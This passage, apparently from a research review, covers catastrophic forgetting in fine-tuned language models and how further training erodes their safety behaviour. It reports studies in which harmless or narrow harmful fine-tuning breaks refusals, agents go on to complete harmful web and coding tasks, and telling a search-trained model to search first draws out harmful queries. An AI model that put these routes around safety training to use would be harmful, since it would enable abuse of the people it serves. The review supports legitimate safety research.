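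McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and French called it catastrophic forgetting in a 1999 article. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues wrote in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that many people thought it was inevitable in neural networks. They knew that mixing data from all the tasks during training prevented it, but considered replaying stored data from earlier tasks impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount of stored data would grow with each one.

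Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, works like a set of springs that hold each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most for the old task. The network minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

where θ_i is a weight, θ*_A,i is its value after training on A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i is an entry of the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's outputs. It approximates the curvature of A's loss for that weight, and a program can calculate it from first derivatives alone.

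The third row of the table above uses this penalty with λ = 1. Task B pulls w1 towards 3 and the penalty pulls it towards 1, so it settles at 2 and each task ends up half-solved. Increasing λ to 3 only shifts the compromise, giving losses of 0.125 on A and 1.125 on B. The method misses (3, −1) because it treats each weight separately, and so ignores that lowering w2 would cancel the effect of raising w1. A penalty that included the curvature for pairs of weights would find that solution, but a model with a billion weights has about a billion billion entries in its curvature matrix.

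Even so, the approximation worked well on small problems. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed way, then with a different shuffle. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, while penalising changes according to each weight's importance allowed the network to do both. In a test with ten Atari games, where human-level play on every game would score 10, an agent with ordinary training never scored above 1 in total. With elastic weight consolidation and a few weights reserved for each game, it learned to play several. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on two sets of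 digit tasks that the method greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

### Replay without stored data, and the limits of capacity

A language model can generate its own replay data, which removes much of Kirkpatrick and colleagues' objection. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages much like its pretraining data, such as the start of a report on a clinical trial. During fine-tuning, they penalised the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on these passages. This almost completely prevented the model's scores from falling on three tests of science and general knowledge.

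When they instead trained the model to imitate replacement text from another developer's pretraining data, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest this was because the model had to learn another unfamiliar kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

Marek and colleagues also found a case where a model does run out of capacity. They pretrained two models with 6 million parameters each on mostly English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with self-generated replay. The first, pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. This limit could matter in practice, because developers sometimes train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.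 The two-weight example is a better guide to models with spare capacity.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can severely damage abilities a model already has. In the experiments in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), it lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. One fine-tuned model improved from 40.6% to 65.0% at mathematics but stopped following instructions about how to format its answers.

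Shenfeld and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Because a gentler training run both learns and forgets less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved, rather than relying on a single pair of runs. Old abilities stayed nearly constant as the new skill improved under reinforcement learning, but declined under supervised fine-tuning. The decline was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains came with substantial forgetting.

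*Retaining by Doing* reports the same pattern for other models and tasks. The supervised runs imitated correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the reinforcement learning runs used a pass-or-fail reward. These are the results in percentage points, where a negative loss is a slight improvement:

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on new task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
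|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

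Supervised fine-tuning produced larger gains only in following instructions and, by a small margin, in Qwen's general knowledge. With a lower learning rate it caused less forgetting, but the model then didn't reach the same level on the new task, even after five times as many passes through the data.

### Why a model's own answers keep it near its start

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current answers (on-policy data), can learn from wrong answers as well as right ones, and often includes a KL penalty. Both groups of researchers tried to find out which of these differences protects old abilities.

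Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on both right and wrong answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Learning from mistakes therefore doesn't explain why the model kept its old abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing the KL penalty did not increase forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The main remaining explanation is on-policy data, meaning that the model trains on its own answers.

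An invented example shows why it helps. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual style 30% of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward multiplies the probability of both kinds of correct answer by the same factor. Once the wrong answers are gone, the model uses its usual style 97% of the time and the unfamiliar one 3%. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln(1/0.31), or about 1.2. If supervised fine-tuning instead uses only examples in the unfamiliar style, a model that imitates them perfectly is just as accurate, but its KL divergence is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, because it has also changed its style.

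*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses forgetting mathematically for a simple classifier. Supervised training can damage earlier predictions even if every label is correct, because fitting the style of the examples also shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. They call this preference for nearby solutions "RL's Razor".

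On this account, supervised fine-tuning should do as well as reinforcement learning if it uses the right examples. In a small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting earlier ones.

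Training on a model's own answers can limit forgetting even when those answers are slightly out of date. *Retaining by Doing* found that a model still forgot a great deal after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers it had written before training began. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and did about as well on the new task as when it was trained on a larger model's answers.

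On-policy data does not always protect old knowledge, though. In a simulation for the same paper, the old knowledge and the new task were two peaks of a probability curve. Reinforcement learning moved a spare peak towards the new task and left the old one almost untouched, but it began to damage the old peak when the new task was far away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar contrast. Supervised training on new data alone leaves no probability on the old behaviour, but if a tenth of the data is old, the old behaviour keeps a tenth of the probability. Reinforcement learning disturbs the old behaviour only very slightly if the old and new behaviours are far apart. However, the target for reinforcement learning in this analysis already includes the old behaviour, so the result is partly built into the assumptions.

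### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed as an empirical law that the KL divergence between the starting and trained policies, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. If the law holds, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

The main evidence comes from a small network that learned to classify both clothes and digits and was then trained further on the digits. In this second stage, any even digit was accepted as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different policies were equally correct. Forgetting was measured by how much the network forgot about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence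 explained 71%.

The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence of the old policy from the new, KL(old ‖ new), but the theorem about reinforcement learning concerns KL(new ‖ old). In the small network, KL(new ‖ old) predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%, so the mismatch may not matter much. Still, the theorem does not strictly explain the law.

Later results are mixed. *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, as the law predicts. But when Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning on its own earlier answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the larger model's answers gave a higher divergence, 9.2, but a smaller loss, 11.9 points. The law may therefore distinguish broad types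 of training better than it ranks runs of a similar type.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on documents containing new facts. Adding a KL penalty did little to reduce the losses in instruction following, mathematics and programming. This suggests that developers cannot rely on such a penalty to prevent forgetting, though it does not test the law directly. They also had the model rephrase the documents before training on them. This made the data closer to on-policy, but the model forgot about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the facts were still new and the model would rarely have produced them unprompted.

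*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning retained more old ability than a supervised one, despite a larger KL divergence. It also kept 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model had used for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised model. These results are weak evidence for or against the law that forgetting increases with KL divergence on the new task, because the study measured divergence on the old tasks, started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, and tested only one model.

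### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier experiments made reinforcement learning look less prone to forgetting than it is. Some used old datasets that the model had probably seen in pretraining, and others used a narrow range of tasks. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts.

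| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| Best standard reinforcement learning method | 70.1% | 55.9% |

Reinforcement learning still did better, but it lost 14 points on average, and that includes the last task, which the model had no time to forget.

Luo and colleagues trace the problem to where developers measure KL divergence. The usual penalty compares the old and new policies on prompts from the new task, whereas forgetting is a change in behaviour on the old ones. They prove that

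loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H K / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and K is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The guarantee is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, even a divergence of 0.001 per token allows a loss of 0.71. But it does identify the quantity that matters, and it suggests why Shenfeld and colleagues' law holds in some experiments and not others. Movement on the new task is a good guide to movement on the old one only if the two are similar enough.

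The old task's data is often unavailable, so Luo and colleagues returned to the idea behind elastic weight consolidation. Their method treats the weights that moved most during earlier tasks as important and penalises later changes to them. Final accuracy rose from 55.9% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights raised it only to 56.2%, so nearly all the improvement came from the choice of weights.

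Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting even when the task never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that a problem drops out of training whenever all the model's attempts at it score the same. Once the model has mastered a problem, training therefore stops reinforcing that skill, and updates from other problems can gradually undo it. If the model then starts to fail some attempts, the problem returns to training and the model may relearn it. But if the model gets so much worse that it fails every attempt, there is no correct attempt to reinforce and the skill may not return.

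To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, once in their original order and once shuffled. The data and settings were otherwise identical. They divided the result into two parts, so that

net improvement = best improvement reached on each problem − amount lost since that best

On programming, Llama 3.2 3B peaked at 41.8 points with the original order and then lost 12.4, leaving 29.4. With the shuffled order, it peaked at 37.5 and lost 4.3, leaving 33.2. In all six combinations of model and subject, the model reached higher peaks with the original order but lost more afterwards. In five of the six, it also ended up able to solve fewer problems when given 64 attempts. A rising overall success rate can hide these losses.

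Developers can't shuffle answers the model hasn't written yet, but they can replay old ones. Mixing earlier successes into the ordered training reduced the losses in all six cases. Shen and colleagues found that it also reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning itself.

### Erased or only unexpressed?

A model that fails a test it used to pass may still have the knowledge it needs. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) devised a way to tell whether it does. They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them, such as a person's date of birth. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

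They then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each one briefly on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100% in the copies from the first 150 steps and reached 96% in the copy from the end of training. The biographies were invented independently, so relearning one person's birthday can't reveal another's, and a model that had lost the facts should have failed the test. The earlier drop in accuracy was therefore mostly due to the model no longer using its knowledge to answer that kind of question. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and they found a similarly rapid recovery for refusals of harmful requests.

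The test is less conclusive for general skills. A few programming exercises could teach a model something that helps with other exercises, so what looks like recovery might be new learning. A sensible control would be to retrain a model that never had the skill in the same way and see whether it improves as quickly.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, examined how knowledge becomes hidden. They also used invented biographies, but gave two groups of people different sets of possible answers, such as different home towns. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second set. Its recall of the first group went through three stages:

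1. **Collapse:** Questions about home towns all have a similar form, so the first updates push the model's internal states for all of them in the same direction, towards the second set of towns. In a simplified model of the process, most of the old facts still had the right answer ranked first within their own set, but answers from the other set now outranked it.
2. **Recovery:** To answer correctly about the new people, the model must tell them apart. The common shift gets in the way of this, so training partly reverses it, and many old answers return even though the model never sees them again.
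3. **Erosion:** Smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep accumulating, and these cause a slow and lasting loss.

When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

Palit and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model. Its recall of real facts collapsed while it learned random facts about invented people, then recovered. Recall also fell when the model learned the manufacturers of real products, but this time it never recovered. They suggest that the shift stayed useful in this case because the kind of product gives a clue to its manufacturer. But removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So even when further training does not restore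 recall, the model can still store most of the old facts without being able to retrieve them. The experiment used only one small model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

How easily a model loses an ability also seems to depend on how the model acquired it. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on new documents, it lost nearly 15 points in instruction following and more than 25 in mathematics, while abilities that had come mainly from pretraining barely changed. Across tasks, a model's gains after pretraining had a correlation of about 0.9 with its later losses. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. If so, it could also weaken refusals, which models learn after pretraining too.

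## Why does further training erode an agent's safety behaviour?

Later training can weaken refusals even when none of its examples is harmful. Ordinary training data shows a model doing what it was asked, so training on it makes the model more likely to comply in general, including with requests it used to refuse. The model can often still classify those requests as harmful, and a few examples of refusing can restore the refusals. Training also gives agents the skill to complete harmful tasks that they would previously have failed.

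### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on ten deliberately harmful examples was enough to break its refusals, and that fine-tuning on standard harmless datasets could weaken them too (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*).

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little harmless data it takes to erode safety behaviour. They started with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned every copy on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. Fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 gradient steps. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge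 on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Harmful requests answered: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU: before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6, 55.0, 28.0 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5, 52.5, 30.6 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1, 47.2, 27.6 |
| Qwen, standard | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3, 69.7, 50.6 |
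| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.0, 70.9, 49.3 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7, 68.7, 48.5 |

Using about 40 times as many safety examples helped Llama somewhat and Qwen hardly at all.

These settings damaged the models' general abilities enough that a developer would probably notice. Llama's general-knowledge score fell by 14 points in 25 steps, and after 5,000 examples it was barely better than guessing. The results with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, are more worrying in one respect, because a developer who tested only general abilities would have seen little wrong. The standard Llama model answered 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000, by which point its MMLU score had fallen by just 3 points.

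### Four explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one could be true at once.

| Explanation | Why refusals weaken | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow refusals | Safety training changed mainly the first few words of an answer | Restoring those words restores the refusal |
| Fast forgetting | The model holds safety less firmly than its other skills | Other skills learned in the same way survive better |
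| Curvature | The path of training bends towards the weights that safety depends on | Damage starts slowly and then accelerates, even if the first steps avoid those weights |
| Learned compliance | A stronger habit of complying overrides an intact refusal | The model still recognises harmful requests and recovers quickly |

### Refusals a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed the first explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They observed that refusals typically begin with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". A model that has begun its response this way will most likely go on to refuse, while one that has begun with "Sure" will most likely answer.

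An invented example shows why harmless data could do so much damage if this is right. Suppose a model opens with "I cannot" on 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. None of the new training examples opens that way, so training lowers the log-odds of the phrase by, say, 4 on every request. Refusals of harmful requests then fall from 95% to 26%, while refusals of harmless requests fall from 0.1% to 0.002%, a drop too small to notice.

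Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found support for this in agents. Before they trained Llama 3.1 8B to use websites, all its refusals in their web test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave a high probability to openings that began the task. When the researchers forced its answers to start with "I can't", its refusal rate on harmful web tasks rose from 0% to 100%. Guo and colleagues got a similar result by starting answers with "I'm sorry", which cut the share of harmful requests answered from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training.

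However, starting responses with "I can't" did little for coding agents. It raised Llama's refusals of harmful coding tasks only from 2.6% to 11.1%, and the agent still completed 48.1% of them. It also cut success on harmless web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%, so some of the apparent safety recovery on the web came from refusing tasks indiscriminately. The opening words matter a great deal in some settings, but they don't fully explain the loss of safety behaviour.

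### Is safety forgotten faster than other skills?

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* reports that models that learn a downstream task after safety tuning forget that tuning to a greater extent than models trained in the opposite order. The loss also falls disproportionately on safety information about certain groups of people, so an average safety score could hide a large decline for one group. The result shows that training order matters, but not that safety is more fragile than every other skill.

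Guo and colleagues made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%, far less than the collapse in refusals. But Llama had scored 92.6% before any training on SciQ, so the test mostly measured knowledge from earlier training. A fairer comparison would use a skill the model learned through a short round of fine-tuning.

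Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models most easily lose what they gained after pretraining. This suggests a simpler explanation, that refusals may be fragile mainly because models learn them late rather than because of anything specific to safety.

### How curvature could steer training into safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the puzzle that unrelated training can erode refusals. Earlier research suggests that refusals depend on a small number of directions in the space of a model's billions of weights, so an unrelated change should almost always miss them. A random change to n weights has about d/n of its squared length within any given d directions. For 100 directions and a billion weights, that is one part in ten million.

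One explanation is that training follows a curved path. In an invented example, a model has two weights that both start at 0: u, which matters for a new task, and s, which matters for safety.

- **Task loss:** ½(u − 1)² + us + s²
- **Safety loss:** 50s²

At the start, the gradient of the task loss is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only u, and checking this gradient alone would reveal no conflict between the task and safety. With a step size of 0.1, u becomes 0.1. The gradient is then (−0.9, 0.1), so the second step also moves s, to −0.01, and the third moves it to −0.027. Training eventually settles at u = 2 and s = −1, where the safety loss is 50.

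If t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, then early in training s is about −t²/2. The safety loss is therefore about 50 × (t²/2)², or 12.5t⁴, so training for twice as long multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues prove that the safety loss grows at least this steeply early in training if safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the first gradient nearly avoids them, and the curvature of the new task's loss turns later steps towards them.

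The study confirmed in small models that the curvature for safe answers is concentrated in a few directions. The third condition, on which the explanation depends, required too much computation to check, so the study instead measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was generally larger for the datasets that made models more harmful, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. The overlap can't show whether curvature or ordinary gradient interference was responsible, since both would move the weights in those directions.

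Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, which evidently don't always hold. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning on 100 maths problems raised Qwen3 1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama 3.2 3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama scored 1.10 after training on either the same maths problems or a set of dialogue summaries, no worse than before.

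Guo and colleagues' measurements partly fit this theory. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the standard Llama model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% for random examples. As the theory predicts, direct conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it. The theory fits less well with their finding that safety training had reduced the relevant curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers, so the model was not in a sharply curved region when fine-tuning began. During harmless training, the curvature then rose 11-fold in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

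### Learning to comply

The last explanation is that the model has learned to answer without forgetting what is harmful. Guo and colleagues looked for signs of this by converting the model's internal state after each layer into word predictions. In the safety-trained model, refusal words overtook compliance words in the late layers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but compliance words gained strength earlier and ended up stronger.

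They also replaced the model's internal state at the final layer with that of the safety-trained model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because the final state directly determines the next word and replacing it should work wherever in the network the damage is.

Hahm and colleagues provide better evidence that agents still recognise harmful instructions after further training. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones using a model's internal states. In agents that went on to carry out harmful tasks, the classifier still responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools". But its signal was low at the last token before the answer, where recognition of harm would be expected to influence the agent's decision.

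Safety behaviour also recovered quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the share of harmful requests answered back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. General knowledge did not recover in the same way. In one Llama model, the safety examples raised an MMLU score of 30.6 by only 2 points. However, a model could also reach 0% by refusing every request, and multiple-choice tests might not reveal that. Ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it.

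Learned compliance fits the evidence best for short fine-tuning on harmless data, and it is compatible with the idea that refusals depend heavily on the opening words. "Forgetting" accurately describes the change in behaviour but is misleading about what happens inside the model, which seems to retain the information that a request is harmful and lose the link between that information and its answer. After fine-tuning on thousands of examples, the heavy losses in general ability suggest that real forgetting also occurs.

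### Harmless training for web and coding agents

Agents learn from demonstrations of completed tasks, and these demonstrations rarely include a reason to stop. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on harmless web navigation. They also fine-tuned the same three models, plus two commercial ones, on harmless coding. They then gave the web agents 63 harmful tasks on simulated websites and tested the coding agents on RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky programming tasks.

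| Model and training | Harmful tasks completed: before | After | Harmful tasks refused: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 23.8% | 61.9% | 31.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27.0% | 54.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 14.3% | 57.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 43.4% | 66.1% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, coding | 63.3% | 72.4% | 13.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, coding | 58.3% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
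| GPT-4o mini, coding | 30.1% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 50.2% | 77.8% | 19.9% | 3.2% |

Every agent completed more harmful tasks after training, but lost refusals explain only part of the increase. On the 63 harmful web tasks, Qwen's completions rose from nine to 36, even though its refusals also rose from two to eight. Before training, it had failed at most of these tasks, much as it failed at harmless ones. Llama completed 24 more harmful tasks and refused 15 fewer, so at least nine of the extra completions were tasks it had previously neither refused nor finished.

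Training can make an agent more dangerous by making it more capable, even if it is no more willing to do harm. The starting models were poor web agents, with success rates of 2% to 5% on harmless tasks, so some of their apparent safety came from being unable to do the tasks. The coding results are clearer evidence of safety erosion because refusals fell in all five models, although GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by only 3 percentage points. Hahm and colleagues then developed a remedy that automatically searches for opening words that make an agent refuse harmful tasks but still do harmless ones.

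### Narrow harmful data

Training on harmful examples can cause emergent misalignment, even if the examples cover only one subject. The model may then gain a new tendency as well as lose an old restraint.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a model that reads images and text, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with questions and racially stereotyping answers. They tested it on 250 questions about unrelated images and 150 unrelated text prompts. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The results are average severity scores, not percentages of bad answers.

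The original model scored 1.4 on the image questions. After training, the average was 70.7 on images and 41.2 on text. With a much smaller LoRA update, the average was 39.1 on images but only 1.2 on text, so a text-only test would have missed the problem. The training examples all included images, which may be why image questions brought out the behaviour more readily. But the image and text sets also contained different questions, so the images may not explain the whole gap.

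Gulati and Raval also report that mixing 10% harmful data into the training set produced a score of 39.12, with a margin of 1.51. The figures for the smaller LoRA update are identical, which may reflect a copying error, so the 10% result needs confirmation.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives a good reason to keep the two kinds of data apart. It compares agents fine-tuned on harmful actions with agents fine-tuned on harmless tool use. Scores on four general tests, covering dangerous knowledge, gender bias, toxicity and truthfulness, fell by similar amounts for all the agents, and none lost general knowledge. But their misbehaviour when acting as agents clearly depended on the training data. It also persisted after the researchers filtered out the harmful actions, possibly because the remaining actions still carried traces of the prompt that produced them.

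The timing may also differ. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code master that task before they become broadly misaligned. In Guo and colleagues' harmless training, refusal was among the first behaviours to disappear.

### Does reinforcement learning do the same damage?

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety datasets among its tests of old abilities, so the small average losses it found are mildly encouraging for safety too. Two studies from 2025 tested safety directly, and their results seem to conflict.

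Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning on automatically checked mathematics and code tasks preserved or improved safety. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful prompts, about 1,400 prompts in all.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (first titled "Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search is Unsafe"), Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions using a search engine, rewarding them for matching the correct answer exactly. They found serious damage to the models' safety behaviour, though the trained models refused ordinary harmful requests about as well as before. Qwen's refusal scores before and after training were within a point of each other, at around 92 out of 100. A typical response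 to a question about money laundering was to decline and search for its legal consequences instead.

The refusals failed when the model searched first. Yang and colleagues either told the model to begin with a search or started the answer with a search themselves. The starting model still tended to look for something harmless, but the trained model often sent a series of harmful queries, each covering another step of the crime. The trained model's safety score for search queries was up to 68.6% lower than the starting model's for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama. Even when the researchers started the answer with a refusal and then opened a search, the trained models searched for harmful material, which is more evidence that a safe opening isn't always enough.

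Ordinary training on harmless questions created the weakness that an attacker exploits by telling the model to search first. With web access, the trained Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases even without being told to search first.

Cho and colleagues' theory helps to explain how both results could hold. It treats an answer as following one of several possible paths, each with a probability g of earning the reward and a probability s of being safe. Training multiplies the starting probability of each path by w = exp(g/β), as in the formula for reward hacking. It follows that

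new safety rate − old safety rate = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both under the starting policy. If safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to succeed, the covariance is zero and the safety rate does not change.

For example, suppose β is 0.2 and a model takes a careful, safe path 90% of the time and a direct, unsafe one 10% of the time. If both paths succeed half the time, the model still takes the safe path 90% of the time after training. If the direct path succeeds 70% of the time and the careful one 50%, the safe path's share falls to 77%. If the direct path always succeeds and the careful one never does, it falls to 6%.

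In mathematics, whether an answer is correct has little to do with whether the model would refuse to help a criminal. In search, a query that closely matches the user's question is more likely to find the right answer than one that changes the question. Yang and colleagues saw this trade-off over 200 training steps, as accuracy on questions rose and search safety fell. Both studies used automatically checked rewards, so checkable answers alone don't protect safety, which depends on the habits the reward favours.

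However, the formula applies only to prompts used in training, which included no harmful requests, so it can't be used to predict how a habit learned on harmless questions will carry over to harmful ones. The studies also tested different things. Cho and colleagues examined written answers, while Yang and colleagues found the damage mainly in actions. Their results largely agree on ordinary refusals, which both studies tested. In Cho and colleagues' study, three of the six models trained with reinforcement learning started from versions without instruction tuning, which probably refused few requests to begin with.

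### Agents that keep learning after release

Some agents continue to change while in use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines how such an agent can become less safe, without an attacker, through changes to its model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task).

| Route | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A 7-billion-parameter model trained itself on coding problems it had invented | The share of safe responses fell to 59.5%, from a starting level above 62.75% |
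| Memory | A coding agent saved lessons from earlier tasks | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents wrote tools for one task and reused them in another | 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe tools or unsafe use of them |
| Workflow | An optimiser rearranged the steps to improve coding scores | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

Only the first route, self-training, changes the weights. The method, Absolute Zero, is reinforcement learning with automatic checks on code. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even though the problems the model made for itself contained nothing explicitly harmful, so Cho and colleagues' reassuring result does not hold for all reinforcement learning of this kind. In a separate experiment, a computer-use agent that had avoided phishing websites stopped doing so after self-training.

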